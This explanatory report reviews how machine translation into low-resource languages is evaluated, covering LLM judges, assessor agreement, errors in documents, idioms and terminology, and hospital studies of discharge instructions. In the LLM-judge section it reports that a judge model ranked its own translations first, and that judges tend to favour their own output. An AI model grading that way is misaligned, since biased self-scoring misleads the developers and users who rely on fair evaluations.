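An automatic judge might mark down correct but unfamiliar Icelandic more than simple phrases that resemble common training text. That would favour systems whose mistakes resemble that text. If the judge marked every Icelandic translation down by the same amount, the ranking of systems wouldn't change.

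Scores from newer LLM judges also differ most for languages with little text. Tencent graded the same translations with two methods, TransRubric and GEMBA. TransRubric averaged the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, while GEMBA used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Both methods used reference translations. Each cell gives the TransRubric score, then the GEMBA score, for systems with reasoning on.

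| System | English with well-documented languages | English with 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin with five minority languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 / 91.8 | 93.8 / 88.1 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 / 93.2 | 95.1 / 90.8 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 / 92.3 | 94.1 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8 / 92.1 | 96.6 / 89.4 | 92.2 / 67.9 |

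The last column averages scores for translation in both directions between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Cantonese, and Kazakh in Arabic script. TransRubric and GEMBA scores differ by 2 to 5 points in the first column, 4 to 7 in the second, and 17 to 24 in the last. A developer using TransRubric would conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol translates these minority languages nearly as well as the well-documented ones, but the same translations score about 20 points lower with GEMBA.

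The third column is based on a different set of texts, which could explain some of the gap. But the disagreement between the two methods can't come from the translations, because both were applied to the same ones. Only people who read Tibetan or Uyghur could judge which method is more accurate.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ranks first in every column under TransRubric, where it is one of the judges, but never higher than third of the four under GEMBA. Judges tend to favour their own output, which may explain the difference, though the two methods' different grading instructions could also have contributed.

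### Few assessors, or assessors who disagree

All these tests assume that human scores are correct, but in low-resource languages those scores may come from only a few people. For each language, WMT had every assessor score the same set of passages, then averaged the correlations between pairs of assessors.

If each passage gets *k* ratings and two assessors' scores have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average rating is

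reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Even a score that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with those ratings at only the square root of their reliability. The last column gives this upper limit for two ratings per passage, the number WMT used.

| English into | Assessors | Agreement (*r*) | Highest possible correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
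| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

In Maasai, even a perfect automatic score would reach a correlation of only about 0.54 with human ratings of individual passages. A researcher might wrongly blame the score for this low correlation. Making the average rating 90% reliable would take about 44 ratings per passage in Maasai, compared with two in Bhojpuri.

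Agreement can be low even when the assessors are good. Most of the Chinese translations were good, so the assessors had only small differences to judge. The Maasai scores were also bunched together, but near zero. In Egyptian Arabic, the assessors could agree almost perfectly just by separating Egyptian from Modern Standard Arabic.

Scores for whole systems are more reliable than scores for passages, because random disagreements cancel out over the roughly 370 ratings that each system received. Preferences that the assessors share remain in the scores. If all four Maasai assessors dislike a spelling or a regional word, their ratings will consistently reflect it. Statistical tests can't detect such shared preferences. WMT's test ranked Gemini significantly above the human translation in Maasai, by 9.8 to 9.6, a difference that no reader would notice.

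Annotators can score the same translation very differently, even in a well-documented language pair. Tencent had 10 professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When Tencent's two model judges scored each translation 10 times, the average standard deviation was 3.3. *Hy-MT3* presents this as an advantage of the judges, but repeating the same two judges isn't comparable to asking 10 different people. Consistent scores can also be inaccurate, since a judge that gave every translation 70 would have a standard deviation of zero.

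Tencent's comparison of accuracy is more useful. English translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the averages of the revised scores became the standard. When choosing the better of two translations, the judges agreed with this standard 59.9% of the time and the annotators 54.7% on average, though three of the ten annotators did better than the judges. Guessing would be right about half the time, so neither group was very good at telling these translations apart.

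The assessment of Serbian shows what can go wrong in a human assessment that looks sound. People write Serbian in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, but the 2025 task asked for Cyrillic. A translation researcher who checked the official marking found that assessors had missed words that don't exist in Serbian and marked correct passages as errors. Some assessors marked every word of a Latin-script translation as wrong, yet their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

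The researcher reassessed 40 documents from nine translators, including the human one. Gemini remained clearly ahead of the human translation. Claude 4 and an anonymous online service had both scored at least 90 in the official assessment, but in the reassessment they looked no better than UvA-MT, which had scored 76.2 and written almost entirely in Latin script.

The researcher also marked especially natural and idiomatic passages, which ESA doesn't reward. GemTrans, which was in the middle of the official ranking, had the most. They covered 5.7% of its words, compared with 4.2% for the human translation, but it also made many grammatical errors. These findings come from one person's reading. The language has millions of speakers and plenty of qualified translators, but few people could do the second check in Maasai or Northern Sámi, so similar mistakes would be much harder to catch in those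 languages.

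## Error analyses of long, figurative and specialised texts

An overall score doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. The organisers of the WMT25 (2025) competition warn on its website that a fluent but seriously misleading translation can go unnoticed in an average score when the translations around it are good. They therefore invite researchers to submit test suites, sets of texts built around one difficulty, such as legal terms or slang. Other researchers use speakers of the language or model judges to classify the errors in ordinary translations.

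Some texts are hard to translate because their meaning depends on context. The Yorùbá pronoun *ó*, for example, can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a translator working into English has to check an earlier sentence to see who or what it refers to. Users can also supply context to help the model, such as the rest of the document, a glossary or an instruction. But this can make the translation worse, because a model that is weak in a language may handle a long text less well than a short one.

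### Which errors are most common

In *AfriScience-MT*, Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) counted errors in translations of scientific texts. Science writers summarised 230 research papers in plain English, and professional translators put the summaries into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yorùbá and Zulu. Four models from OpenAI and Google then translated whole documents in both directions, and two other models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified the accuracy errors.

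| Type of error | Share of accuracy errors |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong translation | 77% to 80% |
| Omission | 13% to 17% |
| Addition | 5% to 7% |

These shares don't show how serious the errors were. A single missing "not" can distort the meaning more than several clumsy word choices. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also graded its own translations, and nobody checked the judges' counts against those of someone who speaks the language.

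That check matters because an earlier LLM judge got such counts badly wrong. *AFRIDOC-MT* (Alabi, Azime and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to count content errors in health articles that GPT-3.5 had translated into Amharic. GPT-4o found an average of 7.2 errors per document when GPT-3.5 had translated sentence by sentence and 3.3 when it had translated in ten-sentence chunks. Human assessors, however, rated the sentence-by-sentence translations higher, at 14.6 out of 100 compared with 1.7 for the chunked ones. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, but the shares in the table are still estimates.

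Speakers who read the outputs found some errors typical of low-resource languages. GPT-3.5 often repeated words and phrases when it translated longer passages, except in Swahili. In Yorùbá, it left out some of the accents and dots or used them inconsistently. These marks distinguish words such as *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ́* (hoe) and *ọkọ̀* (vehicle). Readers can often, but not always, guess which word is meant.

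Alabi and colleagues also ran a language-identification program on the outputs. They found that models, especially open ones, sometimes wrote English or a different African language when asked to translate into an African language. Models rarely used the wrong language when translating into English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o occasionally returned nothing for Yorùbá and Zulu, in fewer than 10% of cases.

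Readers can spot repetition, a blank page or a paragraph of English without knowing the language well. An invented word, a borrowing from a neighbouring language or a missing clause is harder to notice. A fluent sentence whose meaning differs from the source is the hardest to catch, as in the Kanuri example where safety advice became a statement about meetings.

### Whole documents in five African languages

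AFRIDOC-MT contains 334 health articles and 271 technology articles, which professional translators translated into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu. The translators worked one sentence at a time but could see the whole article. Articles average between 30 and 37 sentences, which is too long for some of the models, so the researchers compared translating single sentences with translating chunks of ten.

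The translated pieces were joined back into full articles and scored with chrF. Each cell gives two scores for health articles translated from English, the first for translation by sentence and the second for translation by chunk.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Yorùbá | Zulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 / 29.6 | 64.2 / 63.8 | 79.8 / 80.2 | 29.3 / 29.6 | 69.0 / 69.5 |
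| GPT-3.5 | 20.4 / 11.6 | 44.3 / 23.1 | 76.7 / 76.1 | 21.3 / 10.1 | 51.1 / 29.2 |

Chunks made little difference to GPT-4o outside Amharic. GPT-3.5 lost roughly half its score in every language except Swahili, which it already translated well.

Three people per language also rated some of the health translations from 0 to 100. The table includes two versions of LLaMAX3, a Llama model with extra training in more than 100 languages. The researchers fine-tuned one on single sentences and the other on ten-sentence chunks.

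| System | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Yorùbá |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, by sentence | 14.6 | 29.6 | 66.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5, by chunk | 1.7 | 16.4 | 68.3 | 4.2 |
| LLaMAX3 trained on sentences, by sentence | 64.5 | 81.5 | 57.9 | 65.1 |
| LLaMAX3 trained on sentences, by chunk | 27.4 | 45.7 | 50.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaMAX3 trained on chunks, by chunk | 38.5 | 76.7 | 62.4 | 64.9 |

The study also lists human scores for Zulu, but the team writes that it couldn't recruit Zulu annotators, so this table leaves them out.

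LLaMAX3 trained on sentences did much worse on multi-sentence chunks, often stopping too early or repeating itself. Training on chunks removed most of this loss in Hausa and all of it in Swahili and Yorùbá, but not in Amharic. The loss probably occurred because the model had never learned to write long passages in these languages, rather than because the extra sentences were confusing in themselves.

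When GPT-4o translated into English, by contrast, its average score rose from 71.2 by sentence to 74.4 by chunk. Scores improved for all five source languages, most of all for Yorùbá (69.1 to 73.8). They kept rising as the chunks got longer, while scores for translation into the African languages generally fell. One likely reason is that surrounding sentences help a model understand a text, but a longer translation into a language it writes badly gives it more chances to make mistakes.

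### Newer models on long texts

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models handle documents much better. When Abdulmumin and colleagues gave models no sample translations, GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-4o by 7.0 COMET points on single sentences (65.0 against 58.0) and by 16.2 on whole documents (48.3 against 32.1). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also scored 48.3 on documents. COMET scores may behave differently on long texts, so GPT-5.4's lower document score doesn't prove that it translates documents worse than sentences, but the ranking of the models is better evidence. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, which would probably do better still.

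Smaller open models have improved too. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) describes models trained further on African-language text. Although these models had not trained on AFRIDOC-MT, they did well on ten-sentence chunks of its health articles, and in some translation directions they beat a Llama model fine-tuned on that collection.

### When more of the document helps

Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenWHO*, tested directly whether supplying the document improves translation into low-resource languages. Their texts come from the World Health Organization's training courses, which sat behind a login page, so models are unlikely to have seen the translations. The main test used one course, on hand hygiene, in nine languages including Tetun, Somali, Sinhala and Georgian. The models translated it in five ways:

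- one sentence at a time, with no context
- one sentence at a time, with the sentences before and after it
- one sentence at a time, with the whole document in the prompt
- the whole document at once
- the whole document at once, followed by a request to review and improve the result

The researchers ran similar tests on news and fiction in five other languages. Having the whole document helped the best models more with health texts and fiction than with news, probably because a course on hand hygiene uses the same few terms throughout and a story keeps returning to the same people. Weaker models benefited less.

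Merx and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with NLLB, which translates one sentence at a time. Gemini scored 4.8 chrF++ points higher on health, 7.7 higher on fiction and 1.2 higher on news. These differences reflect both the added context and the change of model, so they overstate what a user would gain just by pasting in the whole document.

Training on longer passages can greatly improve translation, but the gain depends on the test. In *DocHPLT* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.5 BLEU from English into Icelandic after training on single sentences and 32.1 after training with more context. Training on full documents, however, was consistently worse than training on ten-sentence chunks. On a second set of texts, from WMT24++, there was no clear trend, and some models did best after training on single sentences. The researchers suspect that differences in document length explain this,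 so a model may do well partly because the test passages are about as long as the ones it trained on.

Abdulmumin and colleagues supplied context in another way, by including one translated document in each model's prompt as an example. The example raised the average score of TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google, from 40.5 to 44.0. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not improve on average, although their scores for individual languages changed a lot. Gemini's score into Zulu rose from 35.0 to 44.9, while its score into Yorùbá fell from 48.9 to 44.2. Each language had only 28 test documents, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

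### Working out who a sentence is about

Models can get a sentence wrong because they lose track of a person mentioned earlier. In the single-language round trips, they had trouble when a passage contained two people of the same gender. Alabi and colleagues had GPT-4o count errors in how sentences connect, but found its judgments of African languages too inconsistent to rely on, so it is still unclear how often models get pronouns wrong in Yorùbá or Amharic.

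A WMT test suite called GENDER1PERSON measures a related problem in Serbian, which has much more text. English "I bought" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but in Serbian a man writes *kupio sam* and a woman *kupila sam*. The suite contains 1,000 Amazon product reviews and scores each system from −100 (every reviewer is translated as a woman) to 100 (every reviewer is translated as a man).

Kocmi and colleagues report that most systems preferred the masculine and none preferred the feminine overall. Seven systems scored between −10 and 10, which counts as balanced in this suite, but even these favoured one gender or the other depending on the product.

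Translating the whole review at once helps only if the reviewer mentions something that reveals their gender, such as being a mother. Otherwise, the user has to specify it in an instruction such as "the writer is a woman".

### Idioms and proverbs

To translate an idiom, a model has to identify its meaning and recognise when its words are used literally. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tested both abilities with 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects. Twelve of these are low-resource, including Kazakh, Minangkabau, Sundanese and Yorùbá. The model chose each idiom's meaning from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the low-resource group.

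| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idiom alone | 92.5 | 84.0 | 67.3 |
| Figurative use | 94.8 | 86.7 | 76.4 |
| Literal use | 52.9 | 58.9 | 53.3 |
| In a sentence | 69.5 | 68.5 | 58.8 |
| In a conversation | 78.2 | 77.1 | 70.9 |

The two strongest models knew most of the idioms, even without context. They did much worse when the words were meant literally. This is like reading "the farmer kicked the bucket" as "the farmer died" in a story where he kicks an actual bucket. Scarcity of text doesn't explain this, because Gemini did even worse on literal uses in Chinese, Japanese and Russian (40.2%), which have far more text. The test's question, "What does the phrase mean?", may have contributed, because it invites the idiom's dictionary meaning.

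All three models scored 8 to 12 points higher when the idiom appeared in a conversation instead of a single sentence. The context clearly helped them understand a low-resource language in this test. But the conversations may contain plainer clues to its meaning than real ones do, because GPT-5 drafted them before speakers revised them.

GPT-5's draft conversations in Yorùbá, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic were almost unusable, and the speakers rewrote nearly all of them. A model can therefore recognise most of a language's idioms even when a closely related model can't write a usable conversation containing them.

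The best translation of a proverb may be a different proverb. For example, "cover ears while stealing a bell" is a literal translation of the Xibe sentence, but an English reader might understand "burying your head in the sand" faster. *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models using 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties. The models had to explain proverbs in English, sort them by theme, and supply a proverb with the same lesson in another language.

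Commercial models did much better than open ones, but all seven models had trouble with dialects, low-resource languages and proverbs that depend on local culture. Sorting proverbs by theme and finding equivalent proverbs were especially hard. The test for equivalents is strict because it compares each answer with a single reference proverb, when several might fit. About two thirds of the collection is in varieties of Arabic, with only 747 proverbs in Kashmiri and 303 in Luxembourgish, so the results are better evidence about Arabic dialects than about very small languages.

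*Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025) tested proverb translation and found that language models generally beat dedicated translation systems and that proverbs translated best between culturally similar languages. It also found BLEU, chrF++ and COMET unreliable for scoring these translations. A literal translation may share more words with the reference than a good equivalent, which may share none.

### Politeness and family relationships

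English often leaves out information that another language requires. Javanese, for instance, has different vocabulary for different levels of politeness. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for Indonesian languages, gives "me" as *kula* in formal speech and *aku* among friends. In Sundanese, "want" is *badé* in formal speech and *arék* in casual speech. A model that uses *aku* in a letter to the writer's boss has translated the word correctly but made the writer sound rude. Translating the letter back into English can't reveal this error, because both words become "me".

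Choosing the wrong family term can change the facts of a sentence as well as its tone. Mongolian has no general word for "brother". *Akh* means an elder brother and *düü* a younger sibling. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) tested translation programs on the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me", which needs *düü* in Mongolian. A system that picks *akh* by default produces the contradiction "My elder brother is three years younger than me." Hungarian, Japanese and Korean pose the same problem. The database behind the test lists 37,370 missing family terms of this kind across 699 languages.

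*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that, in all five languages tested, earlier translation systems changed the meaning significantly more in sentences with terms affected by these gaps than in sentences without them. Current models would probably do better on the brother sentence, which contains the necessary clue. But "My brother called" contains no clue, so even a perfect translator would have to ask for more information.

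*Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) stated a family relationship and asked open models either to write a complete message or to choose the right term from a list. The models could choose terms from the list that they failed to use in their own messages.

### Technical vocabulary

Some technical terms have no established translation in low-resource languages. The translators who worked with Abdulmumin and colleagues reported that scientific papers took up to ten times as long to translate as ordinary texts, so the project switched to plain-language summaries. The translators coined missing terms and compiled glossaries, with 130 entries for Hausa and 587 for Yorùbá. A model's new term will look wrong if it differs from theirs, even if it is sensible.

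Wrong translations made up more than three quarters of the errors, and the researchers conclude from this that terminology is the main cause of failure. The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because "wrong translation" covers any word or phrase with the wrong meaning, and the researchers did not count technical terms separately. They also didn't test whether putting the glossaries in the prompt would help.

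The Nheengatu constitution is still the clearest measured case of a glossary helping a low-resource translation, though similar hints made translations of conversation worse.

Training on text from the same domain also helps, though how much depends on the metric. Abdulmumin and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB on their scientific sentences, on news, or on both, then had it translate scientific text from English into Hausa.

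| Training | COMET | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News only | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Science only | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| Science and news | 56.7 | 67.4 |

Training on news alone produced worse scientific translations than training on scientific text, as measured by both COMET and chrF. It even made NLLB's scientific translations worse than before any of this training, when the model scored 61.9 on COMET. Whether to add news to the scientific text is less clear, because doing so lowered COMET by 6.1 points but raised chrF by 1.1. The paper concludes that mixing doesn't help and says its chrF scores agree, although most of them rose slightly when the team added news.

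Two WMT test suites cover specialised terms in Icelandic. One uses regulations under the European Economic Area agreement, which extends the EU's single market to Iceland. The other, SportsEval, has 300 passages containing 971 terms from football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf. Icelandic has long-established words for all five sports, and using the wrong one can make a sentence unintelligible. Systems had considerable difficulty getting terms right and using them consistently.

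The best system also depended on the text. The table shows each system's rank in the main human assessment, the two terminology suites and a suite of informal Reddit posts. Each suite covered about 35 systems.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Erlendur | ONLINE-G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | 1 | 2 | 2 | not assessed |
| EU regulations | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Sport | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
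| Reddit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 31 |

ONLINE-G, an anonymous online translation service, was the best system at translating EU regulations and among the worst at translating Reddit posts. It may have been trained on official EU translations, but its makers haven't published its training details. The main competition had ranked it too low to qualify for human evaluation, so a lawyer who relied on those results would have missed the best system for translating EU regulations.

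### Slang, dialect and mixed languages

The Reddit posts come from RoCS-MT, a test suite of English text with misspellings, missing vowels, abbreviations and stretched words such as "mooooorreeee". Systems translated the posts into 12 languages, including Bhojpuri, Maasai and Icelandic. Some systems tidied the text into standard language, others tried to keep its style, and some copied the stretched word.

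CometKiwi, the automatic metric used for this suite, sometimes gave higher scores to translations that copied English words. It gives a low score to a text left entirely in English, but it can score a single copied word as if it were a name or a deliberate effect. The rankings for Reddit posts are therefore less reliable than human rankings would be.

The Egyptian Arabic and Romansh results showed that writing in a dialect is harder than reading one. Naming the dialect in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, since the systems that wrote Modern Standard Arabic had been asked for Egyptian.

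There is less evidence about text that mixes languages, although many bilingual people write this way every day. *CodeMixBench* (2025) includes 2,711 mixed-language sentences for translation, across three language pairs. A GPT model created much of the benchmark's mixed text from existing translations. A model may switch languages at tidier points than people do and use standard spelling throughout, so a good score on such sentences wouldn't show that a system can translate real messages between friends.

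## Studies of use in medicine, law and public information

How accurate a translation has to be depends on what the reader will do with it. Errors matter more in a dosage instruction, which a parent may simply follow, than in a message between friends, who can ask each other what was meant. The best evidence comes from hospitals, because several research teams have asked qualified readers to judge both the quality of a translation and how much harm its errors could do.

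### Discharge instructions in Seattle

Patients often leave hospital with written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 sets of these instructions, issued by Seattle Children's Hospital in 2023 and 2024, into 148 sections. Professional translators and Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system from Microsoft, each translated the instructions into four languages. Other professional translators scored every section without knowing whether a person or the machine had translated it.

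The table shows the percentage of sections, and of whole sets, with an error that could harm the patient, impair their care or delay it.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Sets, machine | Sets, professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

One translation had the family check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding, instead of the feeding tube that runs through the nose to the stomach. In another, a warning about changes in sensation after surgery became a warning about "changes in poetry." A third left out the instruction to take rescue medicines.

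Machine translation did about as well as professional translators in Spanish, but almost none of its Somali output was safe to hand out. Families take home all the sections together, so the figures for whole sets matter more to them than those for single sections. Even in Spanish, about a quarter of the machine-translated sets had a significant error.

Of the professional Chinese sets, 59% also contained a significant error, so either the graders were strict or paid translation is less reliable than hospitals assume. Each language had its own two graders, so comparing machine and human translation within a language gives better evidence than comparing Chinese with Somali. Chinese has an enormous amount of digital text, so a shortage of text can't explain its result. Martos and colleagues point to its grammatical distance from English.

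The hospital had also tried a large language model on two sets of instructions per language. Its language staff preferred the dedicated system, and its informatics staff worried that a language model might invent content. Microsoft let the hospital customise the dedicated system with its own past translations in every language except Somali. The customised version was better only in Vietnamese, so the hospital used the standard version for the other three languages.

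### ChatGPT and Google Translate

Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, compared the two systems with professional translators on 20 standard instructions. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both systems got ratings similar to the professionals'. In Haitian Creole, reviewers found potentially significant errors in 33.3% of ChatGPT-4's translations, 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of the professionals'. These percentages are consistent with 60 ratings per system. The difference between ChatGPT and Google Translate would then be only about six ratings, which makes it less reliable than the gap between both systems and the professionals.

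Two studies of instructions written for individual patients were more encouraging, though neither included a low-resource language. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. They put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, by Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions to be accurate.

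Kong's low figure for harm seems to conflict with the Seattle study, where 88% of the machine-translated Chinese sets had a significant error, but the two studies used different systems, texts and definitions. The Seattle graders counted errors that might only delay care, many of which a stricter definition of harm would exclude. A hospital needs to know what the graders counted before it can use either percentage.

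### Spoken advice in six languages

In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) tested an early 2026 version of Google Translate on speech. They chose 14 passages from recordings of real doctors, including fillers such as "um" and "ah". A researcher read each passage into the app, and trained interpreters translated the same passages from the recordings. Professional translators then put the results back into English, and a clinician decided whether each error mattered medically. The table gives the number of passages, out of 14, with an error that mattered medically.

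| Language | Google Translate | Interpreter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

One translation changed advice that applied "every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "if you don't have a headache every morning". It only dropped "even" and moved "every morning", but a patient could take the new wording as a reason to skip the medicine.

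A third of the app's passages had a clinically significant error, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'. With only 14 passages per language, the ranking of the languages is uncertain, and some errors may have come from translating the passages back into English. In Amharic, the interpreter made nearly as many significant errors as the app and had wording errors in more passages (nine, against the app's six). The interpreters had taken a four-week course and none had national certification, which may be typical of what a clinic can find for a less common language. Comparing the app with an ideal interpreter would make it look worse than it does against the interpreters a clinic can actually find.

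### What readers understood

Counting the errors in a translation doesn't show what a patient understands from it. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, tested understanding with 121 adults in London who preferred medical information in Bengali or Sylheti. The volunteers imagined they were helping a relative with myeloma, a blood cancer, and read a booklet explaining that treatment would prolong life without curing the disease. The researchers randomly assigned them a professional translation or one by Google Translate.

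An independent assessor found 11 critical errors in the machine version and one in the professional version. Where the original said the medicine would kill myeloma cells, the machine version told the patient to kill them. Yet 16.4% of those who read the machine version understood the aim of the treatment, compared with 15.0% of those who read the professional version.

This doesn't show that the errors were harmless. Only 39% of one group and 48% of the other correctly answered a true-or-false question about whether the medicines cure myeloma, which is no better than guessing. When readers of a good translation do that badly, a worse translation can't lower the scores much. The test also covered only a few points, so a reader could get them all right and still misunderstand something else.

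A second part of the study had a clearer result. After a practice consultation with a doctor and an interpreter, 60% of volunteers with a bilingual consent form understood the aim of the treatment, compared with 35% of those with an English-only form. A professional had translated the form, so this is evidence for giving people text in their own language, not specifically for machine translation.

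### When the higher average is the worse choice

Systems with similar average scores can differ in how often they make potentially harmful mistakes. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate from September 2024 in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 had an average rating of 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful translations of three sets of instructions, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 produced none.

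In that study, the system with the best average also had the fewest harmful errors, but a system can have the best average without having the fewest harmful errors. In an invented example, assessors score two systems' translations of hospital leaflets on the MQM scale, and both averages are well above the pass mark of 80.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 92 | 87 |
| Leaflets with a critical error | 6 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
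| Expected number among 500 leaflets | 30 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one among ten leaflets | 46% | 10% |

The better system depends on how much a critical error costs. Suppose that each faulty leaflet does as much damage as losing *C* points of quality, on top of what the score already deducts. Then

value of A = 92 − 0.06*C*

value of B = 87 − 0.01*C*

and the two are equal when *C* is 100. Someone skimming foreign news to decide which articles deserve a proper translation loses little when one is badly wrong, so *C* is far below 100 and A is better. For dosage instructions, *C* is far above 100 and B is better. But B would still give five patients in 500 a leaflet with a critical error, which may be too many if nobody checks it.

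A reviewer can matter more than the choice of system. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten critical errors, system A's critical error rate falls from 6 in 100 to 0.6 in 100, which is lower than system B's rate without review. The reviewer might also prefer A because its other translations need less correction.

Most of the clinical studies are too small to tell two such systems apart. In Wu's study, ChatGPT-4 made no critical errors in 12 translations, but a system with A's error rate would have a 48% chance of doing the same. To be 95% confident that a system makes critical errors in fewer than 1 in 100 texts, a hospital would need to check about 300 texts in each language it wanted to use and find no critical errors.

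### Editing instead of translating from scratch

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, measured how much human editing improves machine translation. They used 20 short texts from a children's hospital, translated into six languages. For each text, evaluators compared a raw translation by ChatGPT-4o (the November 2024 version), the same translation after a professional had edited it, and a professional's own translation. The 42 evaluators were linguists, doctors and family caregivers.

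The raw translations did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, they averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations and 3.9 for the edited ones. In Bengali, the raw translations were about as good as the professional ones (3.6 against 3.5), a much better result than Google Translate's in the London booklet. Across all languages, evaluators preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

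Editing usually saved time too, as the average number of minutes per text shows.

| Language | Professional translation | Editing ChatGPT-4o's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 |
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 |

In Armenian, the raw text needed so much correction that editing saved hardly any time. The Somali result is more worrying because ChatGPT-4o's output was also poor, but editing took under four minutes per text, and linguists rated the edited versions less accurate and less fluent than the professional translations. The editing may have been too light, which is a known risk when people check text that looks finished. The study also can't separate differences in editors' speed from the effect of the language.

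Models have since improved in African languages, so an editor would probably have less to correct in a newer model's Somali translations, but the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

### The US rule on human review

American hospitals can't lawfully leave this choice entirely to a machine. The rule is section 92.201 of title 45 in the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

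- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions usually meet at least one of these conditions, and often all three. The National Health Law Program (2025), a legal advocacy group, explains that the regulations cover nearly every organisation in the health care system.

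The review requirement was still in the code on 20 July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the same set of regulations in October 2025, which has caused some confusion. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination. The decision did not change the translation requirement.

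The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified the requirement by citing error rates in earlier research. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the department found that every study it reviewed reported rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That judgment predates current models, and the later Spanish results don't fit it well. But the rule depends on the text, regardless of how well machines translate the language, so a Spanish dosage leaflet needs the same review as a Somali one.

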